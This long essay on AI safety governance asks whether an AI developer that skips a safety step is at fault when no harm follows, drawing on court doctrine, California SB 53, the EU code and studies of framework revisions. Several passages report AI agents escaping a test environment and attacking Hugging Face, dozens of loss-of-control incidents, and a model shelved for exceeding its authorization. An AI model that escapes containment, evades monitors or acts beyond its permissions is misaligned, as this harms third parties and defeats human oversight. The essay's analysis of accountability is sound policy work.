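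Philosophers disagree about why an act that injures no one can still be wrong. Claire Finkelstein argues that risk is itself a harm, since people have an interest in a low chance of injury and anyone who raises that chance damages the interest. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to setting a trap on land that someone might cross. A walker who takes another path is unhurt, but had fewer safe paths to choose from. Arthur Ripstein argues that an act can be wrong without being harmful. If a stranger lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves everything clean, he has done no damage, but he has used your home without your permission.

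The main opposing argument is that risk often reflects only what people do not know. If a model could never have helped anyone build a weapon, nobody was ever in danger from it, and calling it risky merely described the company's ignorance. The later-test argument rests on this view of risk.

The revolver case is a problem for that argument. Once the cylinder had stopped turning, the chamber under the hammer was already empty, so in this sense the stranger was never in danger either. But the gunman could not defend himself by showing afterwards that the chamber had been empty, because he did not know that when he pulled the trigger.

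A right not to be exposed to any risk would forbid driving, cooking with gas and most other ordinary activities. To avoid this, Sven Ove Hansson has suggested that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but they follow common rules and nearly everyone benefits from the roads.

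A safety framework could help set the terms on which the public bears risk from new AI models. The public gets some benefit from the models, and the developer promises certain precautions. If the developer skips one, it imposes the risk on worse terms than it announced. This is only partly like breaking an agreement, because the public had no say in the terms. The argument also gives little support to a complaint about a three-day delay, which changes the terms very little, but it gives more to a complaint about skipping the only test for help with biological weapons, which changes them a great deal.

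### Justification, excuse and mitigation

The phrase "no harm done" can leave unclear which of three replies to an accusation someone is making. In 1956 the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two of them, justification and excuse. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was wrong, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was wrong but denies full responsibility. Lawyers add mitigation, which means admitting both the wrong and full responsibility for it, and asking for less blame or a lighter penalty.

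| Reply | What the developer claims | Example | Can a safe outcome supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Missing the step was the right choice | A few extra days produced a better test | No, because the choice was right or wrong on the evidence available then |
| Excuse | It was wrong, but the company was not fully to blame | An outside tester withdrew without warning | No, because the outcome came later and explains nothing about why the company missed the step |
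| Mitigation | The company was to blame, but the penalty should be lighter | Nobody needs compensation | Yes, in part |

The better-test argument is an attempt at justification. So is the low-risk argument, if the company had good evidence of low risk when it decided to skip the step. If the evidence was weaker, the low-risk argument might still count as mitigation.

An English case from 1850 helps show why a test run after a release cannot justify that release. A constable named Dadson was guarding a wood when he saw a man leave with stolen timber. The man ran, and Dadson shot him in the leg. The law then allowed a constable to shoot an escaping felon, but stealing wood was a felony only if the thief had certain earlier convictions. This thief had them, though Dadson did not know it. The judges upheld Dadson's conviction for the shooting, because a fact he learned afterwards could not have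 been his reason for it.

A company that releases a model and then discovers that it was safe is in much the same position as Dadson. Some legal theorists think the judges were wrong to convict him. Paul Robinson argues that if the law allowed constables to shoot escaping felons, Dadson did nothing it was meant to prevent. But Robinson would still hold such a person liable for an attempt, because his act would have been a crime if the facts had been as he believed. On either theory, the lucky discovery does not remove the fault.

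### Harmless error

American courts once overturned convictions for very small mistakes. Early in the twentieth century, Missouri's highest court reversed a rape conviction because the indictment left out the word "the" before "State". In 1919 Congress told federal appeal courts to disregard errors that did not affect the parties' substantial rights. Lawyers call these harmless errors.

The Supreme Court explained how to tell whether a trial error was harmless in *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946). A broker named Simon Brown had arranged fraudulent housing loans for several unconnected groups of clients. Prosecutors charged 32 people with a single conspiracy, although their evidence pointed to at least eight separate ones, and the judge wrongly told the jury it could treat them as one. The government argued that the convictions should stand because there was plenty of evidence against each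 defendant. The Court disagreed, holding that an appeal court must ask whether the error itself substantially influenced the jury, and must overturn the conviction if it is left in serious doubt.

Under this test, a skipped evaluation matters if its result could have influenced the decision to release the model. A developer who replies that the model turned out to be safe is making the government's argument in *Kotteakos*, that the error did not matter because the outcome was right.

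In *Chapman v. California* (1967), the Supreme Court held that the side that benefited from a constitutional error must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict. Ruth Chapman and Thomas Teale had declined to testify at their murder trial, and the prosecutor repeatedly urged the jury to treat their silence as a sign of guilt. After the trial, the Court ruled that such comments violate the Constitution. The prosecution could not prove that the comments had not contributed to the verdict, so the Court reversed the convictions.

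A defendant who failed to object to an error at trial usually has to show that it mattered, rather than the prosecution having to show that it was harmless, because an objection would have given the judge a chance to correct it. Outsiders seldom have a chance to object when an AI developer misses a test, since they tend to learn of it long after the release. The developer also benefits from the earlier launch. Both are reasons to ask the developer to prove that a lapse was harmless.

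English judges have a similar rule for decisions by public bodies. A court may refuse to help someone who was denied a fair hearing if the hearing would have made no difference. The best-known warning against relying on this rule is Mr Justice Megarry's in *John v Rees*, a case reported in 1970 about a dispute in the Labour Party in Pembrokeshire. He defended holding a hearing even when the result seems obvious, because the law was full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not", and of settled opinions that changed after discussion. He added that people resent a decision they had no chance to influence.

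Parliament later moved the law somewhat in the other direction. Since 2015, judges in England and Wales have normally had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the breach. They can still grant one for reasons of exceptional public interest.

The English case closest to a broken safety framework is probably *Lumba* (2011). The Home Office had a published policy on detaining foreign prisoners who were awaiting deportation, but for more than two years its officials secretly applied a much harsher one. Two of the detained men sued. The Supreme Court found that officials could and would have detained them under the published policy too. The majority still held that the detention was unlawful, but awarded only nominal damages because the men had lost almost nothing by it. Judged similarly, a developer whose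 procedural breach harmed no one would have broken its promise but would owe little or no compensation.

### Errors that courts never treat as harmless

For a few mistakes, American courts do not ask whether the error affected the verdict. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), a prisoner had confessed to murder to a fellow inmate, a paid informant who offered him protection from other prisoners. One majority of the Supreme Court found the confession involuntary, and a differently composed majority held that an involuntary confession can sometimes be harmless. (The Court then decided that this one was not.)

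Chief Justice Rehnquist explained that judges can weigh wrongly admitted evidence against the rest of the evidence, but can't do the same with a structural error, which affects "the framework within which the trial proceeds". His examples included a trial without a defence lawyer and a trial before a biased judge. A structural error usually leads to a new trial, however strong the evidence of guilt.

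In *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), the Court gave three reasons for this treatment. The right may protect something other than an accurate verdict, such as a defendant's freedom to conduct his own defence. The error's effects may be too hard to measure. Or the error may always make a trial unfair, as when a defendant who cannot afford a lawyer does not get one.

Several breaches by an AI developer could count as structural for similar reasons. A company might give its evaluators a weaker version of the model than the one it releases, delete the logs that reviewers need, or train the model on the reasoning that its monitors read. Each of these breaches damages the evidence anyone would need to judge how much harm it did. A review by someone whose bonus depends on the launch could also count. Releasing a far more capable model without any dangerous-capability tests may be the closest equivalent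 to a trial without a defence lawyer, because nobody had the job of looking for the danger.

Finishing a test three days late would not be a structural breach, and neither would leaving one elicitation technique out of one evaluation. Staff can at least roughly estimate the effect of such lapses if the other evidence is sound.

A developer could list its structural steps in advance and promise that, if it missed one, it would withdraw or restrict the model until it had carried out the whole process properly. A good result from a later test would not shorten the process, just as new evidence of guilt does not cure a trial before a biased judge. This could mean taking a safe and popular product offline, so the list would have to be short. American courts keep their list of structural errors short for the same reason.

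### Who decides that an error was harmless

The comparison with courts helps developers in one respect, because it shows that a demanding system can excuse minor mistakes. Courts once reversed convictions over a missing "the", and few people would want them to do so again.

But an appeal court reviews somebody else's mistake. It has a transcript of the whole trial, hears from both sides and publishes its reasons. A developer that declares its own lapse harmless usually decides what to disclose, hears no opponent and has a financial interest in the answer. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction by a village mayor who was paid for trying a case only if he convicted the defendant. The fee was twelve dollars, far less than a developer has at stake in finding its own breach harmless. The Court held that the defendant had a right to an impartial judge whatever the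 evidence against him.

Developers understand their models better than any outsider does, and many lapses are public only because the developer disclosed them. These are good reasons for a developer to make the initial assessment of whether a lapse was harmless, but weaker reasons to accept that assessment as final. An outside reviewer with access to the test records could check it fairly quickly, since the reviewer would have to examine only one lapse and not the whole safety programme.

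Courts also use the harmless error doctrine only to decide whether to undo a verdict, and they can call an error harmless while still criticising the prosecutor who made it. The equivalent for an AI company would be a decision to leave a model on the market, which would not settle whether the company was at fault.

Some judges have worried that forgiving errors in this way encourages more of them. In a 1946 dissent in *United States v. Antonelli Fireworks*, Judge Jerome Frank complained that his court kept condemning improper remarks by prosecutors and then upholding the convictions. He wrote that prosecutors who wanted to win would gladly accept a "ritualistic verbal spanking" if the conviction stood. Similarly, an AI company may skip or delay a safety procedure if it knows it will only have to publish an apology.

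### California's penalty for breaking a framework

California's Senate Bill 53 lets the state penalise a developer for a breach whether or not it caused harm. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer is large if it had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and trains models above a certain size. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

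Under the penalty clause in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The amount depends on "the severity of the violation", and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The clause does not require the state to prove that anyone was harmed.

The legislators did not make harm a condition of breaching the duty to follow a framework, though they evidently knew how to write such a condition. The same law makes developers report "critical safety incidents", and three of the four kinds involve death, injury or other actual harm. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that amendments had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in harm. So a safe outcome is not a defence to a breach, although a court might treat it as a reason for a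 smaller penalty. The law does not define severity, which could also cover the risk the company created, how long the breach lasted and whether it was deliberate.

The law's good-faith exception applies only to false or misleading statements. If a company honestly and reasonably misreads its own framework, skips a step and announces that it has complied, the exception might protect the announcement, but it would not cover the skipped step. OpenAI's claim that its framework's wording was ambiguous would therefore not automatically protect it under this law, even if sincere.

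The law also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This is much clearer than the phrase "publicly deploy" in Anthropic's policy, which caused the dispute over Mythos Preview. Under California's definition, hand-picked partners count as third parties, so the only remaining question would be whether they had the model mainly to evaluate it.

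*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the law, says the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It explains that the law's aim is to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. If that is the aim, a late or missing report partly defeats it even when the model is perfectly safe.

The law's low maximum penalty is a weakness. Amendments cut it from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly analysis. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law treats as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

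Suppose that skipping a test saves a company $5 million, and that the lapse has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm that people notice. If the state could penalise the company only after such harm, the penalty would have to be $5 billion to cancel out the saving. If investigators could detect half of all skipped tests, whether or not harm followed, a $10 million penalty would be enough.

| When the state can impose a penalty | Chance that the company pays | Penalty needed to cancel a $5 million saving |
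|---|---|---|
| Only after visible harm | 0.1% | $5 billion |
| Whenever investigators detect the breach | 50% | $10 million |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the advantage of penalising breaches that harmed no one, and the limits of California's version. With the same 50 per cent chance of detection, California's maximum fine of $1 million would cost the company $500,000 on average, a tenth of what it saved. Damage to its reputation may well deter it more than the fine.

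### What changes when somebody is hurt

According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the California law does not make developers liable for downstream harm. Victims must rely mainly on tort law, which lets people sue for injuries that others cause them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a victim must show that the developer's conduct caused the injury. Without an injury there is ordinarily nothing to compensate, so tort law parallels the view that results change what someone owes.

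Courts often treat a breach of a safety statute, or of an industry's usual safety practices, as strong evidence of negligence. A breach that cost a company nothing when the outcome was safe could help a victim win damages if the next breach caused harm. But as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, damages cannot adequately deter a company from causing a catastrophe too large for it to pay for. They recommend rules that apply before any harm occurs.

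In one of their hypothetical cases, a company's staff ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes from the test environment and spreads. Two years later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

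Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit alleges violations of the state's unfair competition law and asks the court to end a public nuisance. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus any profits from the alleged violations. The state also says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

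If the state's figures are right, the public did not hear about most of these incidents, and the lawsuit came only after one had hurt another company. OpenAI said that the July attack had not affected customer data or its services. It presumably meant its own customers, because Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed five of its customers' datasets. A developer that judges whether its own incidents were harmless may leave out harm to others.

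In 1989 the philosopher David Lewis partly defended the practice of punishing successful crimes more heavily than failed attempts. He compared it to a lottery in which equally guilty people run the same risk of a heavy sentence, and thought such a lottery might be fair. Penalizing only the safety breaches that cause harm would work in a similar way. But this can deter people only if the penalty is large enough to make up for the small chance of receiving it, and AI developers can risk causing far more damage than they could pay for.

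Penalties for harmless breaches can punish companies for honesty, as Mowshowitz conceded in OpenAI's case. US aviation partly solves this problem. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential safety programme within ten days, though the pilot remains at fault and the violation can still be recorded. The waiver does not cover accidents, so whether a pilot is penalised still depends partly on luck.

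### Late reports under the European code

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, allows some late reports. Developers of the most capable models must normally give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which covers the model's risks and safeguards, by the time they put the model on the market. They may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith and they provide an interim report without delay.

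The interim report must include the developer's reasons for going ahead with the release and any important changes in the risks. The developer can take extra time over the full documentation, but not over the explanation for its decision. This is better than a simple grace period because it preserves most of the purpose of an early report. The good-faith condition also means that a regulator assesses the developer's reasons, whereas developers that break their own frameworks generally assess their own.

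This rule applies whether or not the model turns out to be safe, and it does not allow a developer to run the risk assessment late. A company that released a model first and tested it during the 15 days could hardly give adequate reasons for the release in its interim report.

Other parts of the code are also fairly flexible about time. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers must give documentation within 14 days to companies that build on their models, "barring legitimate reasons for delay". PPC Land's *EU publishes final general purpose AI code of practice* reports that the EU would at first treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not keep every commitment immediately after signing. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act's rules.

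The AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers for negligent as well as intentional breaches. When setting the amount, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. As in California, a safe outcome might reduce the fine but would not prevent one.

### When Anthropic's board hears of a breach

In February 2026, Anthropic updated its policy for reporting breaches of its framework, and it published the policy on 24 March. The update gave staff more ways to report a suspected breach and a way to make informal inquiries.

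Under the July 2026 version of the framework, Anthropic must investigate each report promptly, correct the problem if the report proves true, and document what it found. Staff can report anonymously, and can send reports to at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns that officer's conduct, staff must be able to send it to a board member. The company promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting.

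Anthropic promises to tell the board promptly about a report only if it determines that the report is true and involves "a material safety risk". The board hears about all other reports, including those that proved false, in quarterly updates. A confirmed breach that the company considers harmless could therefore take about three months to reach the board.

This is a reasonable way to keep directors from dealing with every late form, and it is better than a rule based on outcomes because a dangerous lapse can qualify even if nothing goes wrong. But it works poorly for a skipped test. Whether the lapse involved a material risk may depend on what the test would have found, which the company may not know. The company might run the test before it finishes its investigation, get a reassuring result and conclude that the risk was never material. It would then have used the later-test argument to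 decide how soon to tell the board that it had released a model without the evidence its framework required.

Anthropic could fix this by adopting a rule like the one in *Chapman*. Anthropic would presume that a missed evaluation involved a material risk unless evidence from before the decision showed otherwise. The board would then hear promptly about an untested release, while news of a report that was three days late could wait for the quarterly update.

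## Whether a framework's credibility depends on keeping its minor steps

A missed step that barely affects the risk from one model can still change what people expect the developer to do with the next model. Governments, customers and staff want to know whether the developer would, for instance, hold back a finished model while competitors released theirs. A developer is credible to the extent that people can reasonably believe it will follow its framework even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

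Developers seldom face such a choice in public, so outsiders have to judge them mainly by easier steps, such as publishing a report on time. A strict critic would argue that a company that misses easy deadlines will probably fail at harder things too. A more lenient critic would answer that a sensible company concentrates on the most serious dangers.

### What one missed step reveals

Suppose, using invented numbers, that reliable developers miss 5 per cent of minor steps because of illness or ordinary confusion, and careless developers miss 30 per cent. An outsider who knows nothing about a company considers it equally likely to be reliable or careless.

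If the company misses a step, the outsider should raise the chance that it is careless from 50 to 86 per cent, because a careless company is six times as likely to miss one. Keeping a step is much weaker evidence that the company is careful, since even careless companies keep 70 per cent of them. Five kept steps would lower the chance of carelessness from 50 to 18 per cent, and about six would offset one miss.

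But a single miss is this damaging only if the outsider knows nothing else about the company. Even a reliable company has a 64 per cent chance of missing at least one of twenty steps.

| Steps missed out of twenty | Chance that the company is careless |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 4 | 91% |

A late report may make the news while nineteen punctual ones do not, and someone who hears only about the late one will be far too suspicious of the developer. A developer could prevent this by publishing a log of every required step with its due date and completion date, though a careless developer would have good reason not to.

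The calculation also assumes that companies careless about minor steps are careless about costly ones. This may be wrong in a particular case. A company might file a report late because the people who write its reports are busy with a dangerous model.

### Good behaviour while little is at stake

A company might also keep every minor step and still abandon its framework when the framework becomes expensive. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this problem through someone who must decide whether to trust a person with unknown motives. Because only actions can show that the person is reliable, the person benefits from building a reputation by behaving well. In some situations, the person then benefits from exploiting that reputation by betraying the trust.

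*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows how this depends on the stakes. In one example, a manufacturer knows more about demand than the retailer who sets the price. The retailer's interests may differ from the manufacturer's, and the manufacturer gives honest advice only as long as the retailer has never acted on those differing interests. If the biggest deals come later, even a retailer with differing interests may behave well in the small ones, because one selfish decision would end the honest advice.

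AI developers are in a similar position. A developer that outsiders trust may face lighter regulation and find it easier to hire people who care about safety. Even a developer that plans to drop its framework once it interferes with a major release therefore has good reason to file its reports on time until then.

To include such companies in the example, suppose that half of developers are reliable, a quarter are careless and a quarter are opportunists, who miss minor steps as rarely as reliable developers do. Suppose also that reliable developers keep a costly step nine times out of ten, while careless developers and opportunists keep it two times out of ten.

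| What the outsider has seen | Chance that the developer is reliable |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| One minor step missed | 22% |
| Five minor steps kept | 62% |
| Any number of minor steps kept | Never more than 67% |
| One costly step kept | 82% |

A perfect record on minor steps can rule out carelessness but not opportunism, so it can raise the developer's credibility by at most 17 percentage points, while a single miss lowers it by 28. Keeping one demanding step raises credibility more than keeping any number of easy ones.

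OpenAI may have followed a costly step in September 2026. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that the company cancelled the release because the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". The cancellation is better evidence of a framework's credibility than a report published on time, although outsiders cannot tell how much it cost OpenAI. A model that exceeds its instructions may also be a poor product, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to hold it back.

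The Midas Project is much more pessimistic about how developers behave under pressure. In Gallagher's account, the group has repeatedly found that when safety commitments conflict with shipping a model, "the commitments seem to give way". As a watchdog, it looks for failures and will hear less about releases that a company quietly postponed, but its examples concern the decisions that matter most for credibility.

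Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, is more hopeful about small beginnings. In the paper's model, two partners who are unsure of each other jointly decide how much to risk, and each can cooperate or betray. They risk little at first and more as they learn about each other. A partner with little to gain from a long relationship may betray the other early, when betrayal does limited damage. Low-stakes early steps can therefore expose an impatient partner, though not necessarily a patient one.

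Outsiders have less control than Watson's partners, because they do not decide how quickly AI models become more dangerous. How much the stakes rise also matters. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson studied a game in which two players twice choose whether to cooperate or cheat each other. They report in *Starting Small* that a smaller first round can increase cooperation when the second round is larger, "but not too much larger". If the second round is worth far more, even a player who intends to cheat has a strong reason to cooperate in the first round.

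Shelving a flagship model is far more demanding than filing a report. A framework would be a better test of a developer if it also required some moderately demanding steps, such as a short delay before internal use or a paid outside review before each major release.

### The case for looser rules

Some advocates of AI safety think strict compliance can do harm. The best-known is Holden Karnofsky. Williams and Freund note that he led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. When that version appeared in February 2026, he argued that a rigid commitment helps only if its authors predicted the future well enough to choose the right one.

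Karnofsky argued that a badly chosen rule can take safety staff away from more useful work. He gave the example of Anthropic's old policy, which had led the company to concentrate its security work on a few measures against model theft, particularly limits on how much data could leave its systems. He considered those limits a reasonable bet, but worried that the company had neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

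Karnofsky also thought that staff who find a rule unreasonable will try to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. A rule that makes a finding of danger very expensive puts pressure on the people who assess the danger, as he had felt at Anthropic.

These arguments are strongest against the most demanding commitments, such as pausing development until a company can protect its models from hostile governments. They are much weaker against a deadline for a report. But some minor steps, such as an uplift trial on a weak model, also take a lot of work. That effort would make running the trial good evidence that a company keeps its promises, but the specialists who run it could probably do more for safety elsewhere. It would be better to remove the requirement before the trial is due.

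Karnofsky thought frameworks could be useful without rigid rules. He credited the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help). Many teams with other priorities had to contribute, and a public goal backed by the company's leaders helped get the work done. In his view, frameworks work largely because a company would be embarrassed to fall short of a standard it has set for itself.

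This is also a reason not to excuse every lapse. If a rule works because breaking it is embarrassing, outsiders who excuse a missed step weaken the rule. Karnofsky's argument supports having fewer and better rules but gives little support to ignoring the ones that remain.

Williams and Freund similarly think that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. Anthropic's old policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, though an escape clause allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Anthropic could have honored the promise and fallen behind, kept it in the policy and later used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. Williams and Freund prefer the last option because a company that relied on the escape clause would have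 an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

Williams and Freund also acknowledge that some people now trust Anthropic's other commitments less, because many had believed the promise to pause was binding and Anthropic had not corrected them. They worry too that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

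### Breaking a rule and changing it

When a developer breaks a rule, outsiders have been relying on a commitment it didn't keep. If it openly changes the rule beforehand, they can object, ask for a law or stop relying on the rule, so it would be unfair to treat every revision as a breach.

Some critics of version 3.0 felt that Anthropic had broken its word. They had understood the company to mean that it would not release dangerous models at all, rather than only until it announced a change of mind. Defenders replied that the policy had always allowed revisions.

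The defenders are right that Anthropic did not breach its policy by revising it. But a company that always amended a rule just before it became burdensome would never breach its policy either, and it would have no credibility in the sense used here. Revising a policy openly is honest, but it doesn't show that a developer will follow a rule when doing so is hard.

Anthropic changed the old rule before it applied, but partly because it expected the rule to apply. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within about two years, thresholds that required safeguards, and that he did not believe the company could build those safeguards in time without something like a pause. Waiting until the last moment would probably have sent a worse signal to other developers, as Karnofsky thought, and it would also have given outsiders less time to respond.

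A rule change deserves more suspicion when it follows a lapse, especially if it permits the conduct that broke the old rule. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval after running one round of tests three days late. It had a plausible reason and disclosed the lapse, but outsiders could not tell whether it would have made the same change if the tests had been on time.

Changing the rules after something goes wrong can also be the responsible thing for a company to do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began to revise its Preparedness Framework in August and introduced new monitoring that added about 20 per cent in computing overhead. A company that accepts that much overhead is doing more than adjusting its rules to fit its past behaviour.

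OpenAI's response to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex falls somewhere between breaking a rule and changing one. Even if the company had always interpreted its safeguards requirement that way, outsiders learned of that interpretation only when the model came out, so they could not object beforehand.

### Changes that readers are unlikely to notice

A developer can publish a new version of its framework without making the changes easy to find. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often this happens. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and every changelog, marked-up copy or announcement the developers had published about their revisions.

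Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered who had to act, what the commitment covered, what triggered it, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

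For eight of the pairs, the developer had published an account of the revision. These pairs contained 392 material changes, and the developers did not mention 118 of them (30 per cent) even in general terms. Another 134 were partly announced, usually because the developer mentioned a group of commitments without explaining how each had changed. Counting these as unannounced raises the figure to 64 per cent. The other four pairs were revisions by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

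Of the existing commitments that changed, 75 per cent were weakened, removed or moved to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and including these lowers the share to slightly under half. Under the stricter definition, 70 per cent of the weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings.

Some changes to safety frameworks are easy to miss. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI research partly by the example of doubling the rate of progress seen between 2020 and 2024. It removed the number and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy of each revision, but it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. That version dropped a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and Anthropic did not mention this in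 its account of the changes.

The exact percentages are uncertain because Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. The checks used language models, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's policy was one of the documents they coded. Their coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was announced or only partly announced. On a sample of fifty commitments, the stricter rate was 52 and 55 per cent under two of the models' coding, against 58 per cent under Zhu's, so the main result does not seem to depend on one coder.

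Zhu does not conclude that developers deliberately hide changes that weaken their frameworks. The people who write a changelog may be more eager to describe the parts they are proud of. Either way, an auditor who checks a company against the current text will treat every unannounced change as the new standard and find no breach.

This weakens the case for flexible rules as developers now practise them. Revising a rule is more honest than breaking it only if readers can see the revision. Zhu recommends that developers list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the rule, which would take far less work than writing the new version. A developer that did this would make it easier for others to criticise the changes that weaken its rules, so the list would also be some evidence of good faith.

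### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping a step that seems minor and easy to carry out. The dispute is about the Frontier Governance Framework, the document OpenAI uses to meet its legal duties in California. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the complaint.

The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It defines three tiers for each except harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI published the framework in May, but gave no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The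 omission was awkward because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices met specific legal requirements. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project argued that the California law lets a company choose its own rules but requires it to follow them.

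OpenAI's promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* are weaker than the complaint suggests. The company promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the tiers for loss of control exploratory. It also promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere, but doesn't expressly promise to publish the tiers. However, OpenAI says it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, so a reader would reasonably expect it to have assigned some.

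OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does contain relevant evidence. About fifty pages cover alignment and how well people can monitor the model, with sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users and evading monitors. These subjects are close to what the framework defines as loss of control.

For cyberattacks, a reader could also work out the tier fairly easily. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached "Critical", meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Tier 3 in the other framework has almost the same definition. But there is no equivalent level for loss of control. Tier 2 covers a model that can reliably evade many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning, and readers of the system card must decide for themselves whether Astra fits.

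OpenAI can therefore reasonably argue that it broke no express promise to publish tiers. Outsiders cannot tell whether it kept its promise to use them, because it may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. If it never assigned any, it would have to rely on the words "appropriate and practicable" for three releases in a row.

If the missing tiers were a breach, they should count against OpenAI's credibility, but less than three separate lapses would, because one decision about how to use the new framework could explain all three omissions. In the earlier example with only reliable and careless developers, three independent misses would mean a company was almost certainly careless. If one decision explains the omissions here, they are closer to a single miss.

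Karnofsky's objections to rigid rules do not help OpenAI much here. Publishing three numbers would hardly have diverted its safety staff from other work, since they had already done far more demanding work for the system card. A tier for loss of control might have suggested more precision than the science allows, but OpenAI could have published it with that warning.

OpenAI could also have followed Williams and Freund's advice by being open about the constraint. If it considered the tiers too immature to use, it could have amended the framework and explained why. The framework already requires a public changelog within 30 days of any material update. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI tried the tiers and kept the results private, found them impractical, or forgot about them. OpenAI could have clarified this with one sentence in a system card.

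### Whether to punish a lapse that a developer admits

Outsiders often learn of a missed step because the developer admits it, which makes a strict response risky. If critics treat an admitted lapse as harshly as one an investigator uncovers, developers will have good reason not to disclose lapses.

An admission is also evidence about the company. If, in the first example, reliable companies disclose 90 per cent of their lapses and careless ones disclose 10 per cent, an admitted lapse would leave a 40 per cent chance that the company is careless, down from the outsider's initial 50 per cent. Discovering a lapse that the company had kept quiet about would raise the chance to 98 per cent. Silence alone would barely change the estimate, because reliable companies are often silent when they have nothing to report.

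This favours leniency towards developers that admit their lapses, but only while careless developers seldom do so. If outsiders forgave every admitted lapse, careless developers would soon start admitting theirs too. Once careful and careless developers admitted lapses equally often, an admission would no longer distinguish them, and the chance that a developer admitting a lapse was careless would again be 86 per cent. Excusing every admitted lapse would also let developers skip any step they liked, as long as they said so afterwards.

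Suppose skipping a step saves a company 3 units of money, and the penalty for hiding a lapse is 20 if someone discovers the lapse. The penalty could be a fine or damage to the company's reputation.

| Chance of discovering a hidden lapse | Penalty for an admitted lapse | What pays best for the company |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | Skip the step and hide it |
| 10% | 1 | Skip the step and admit it |
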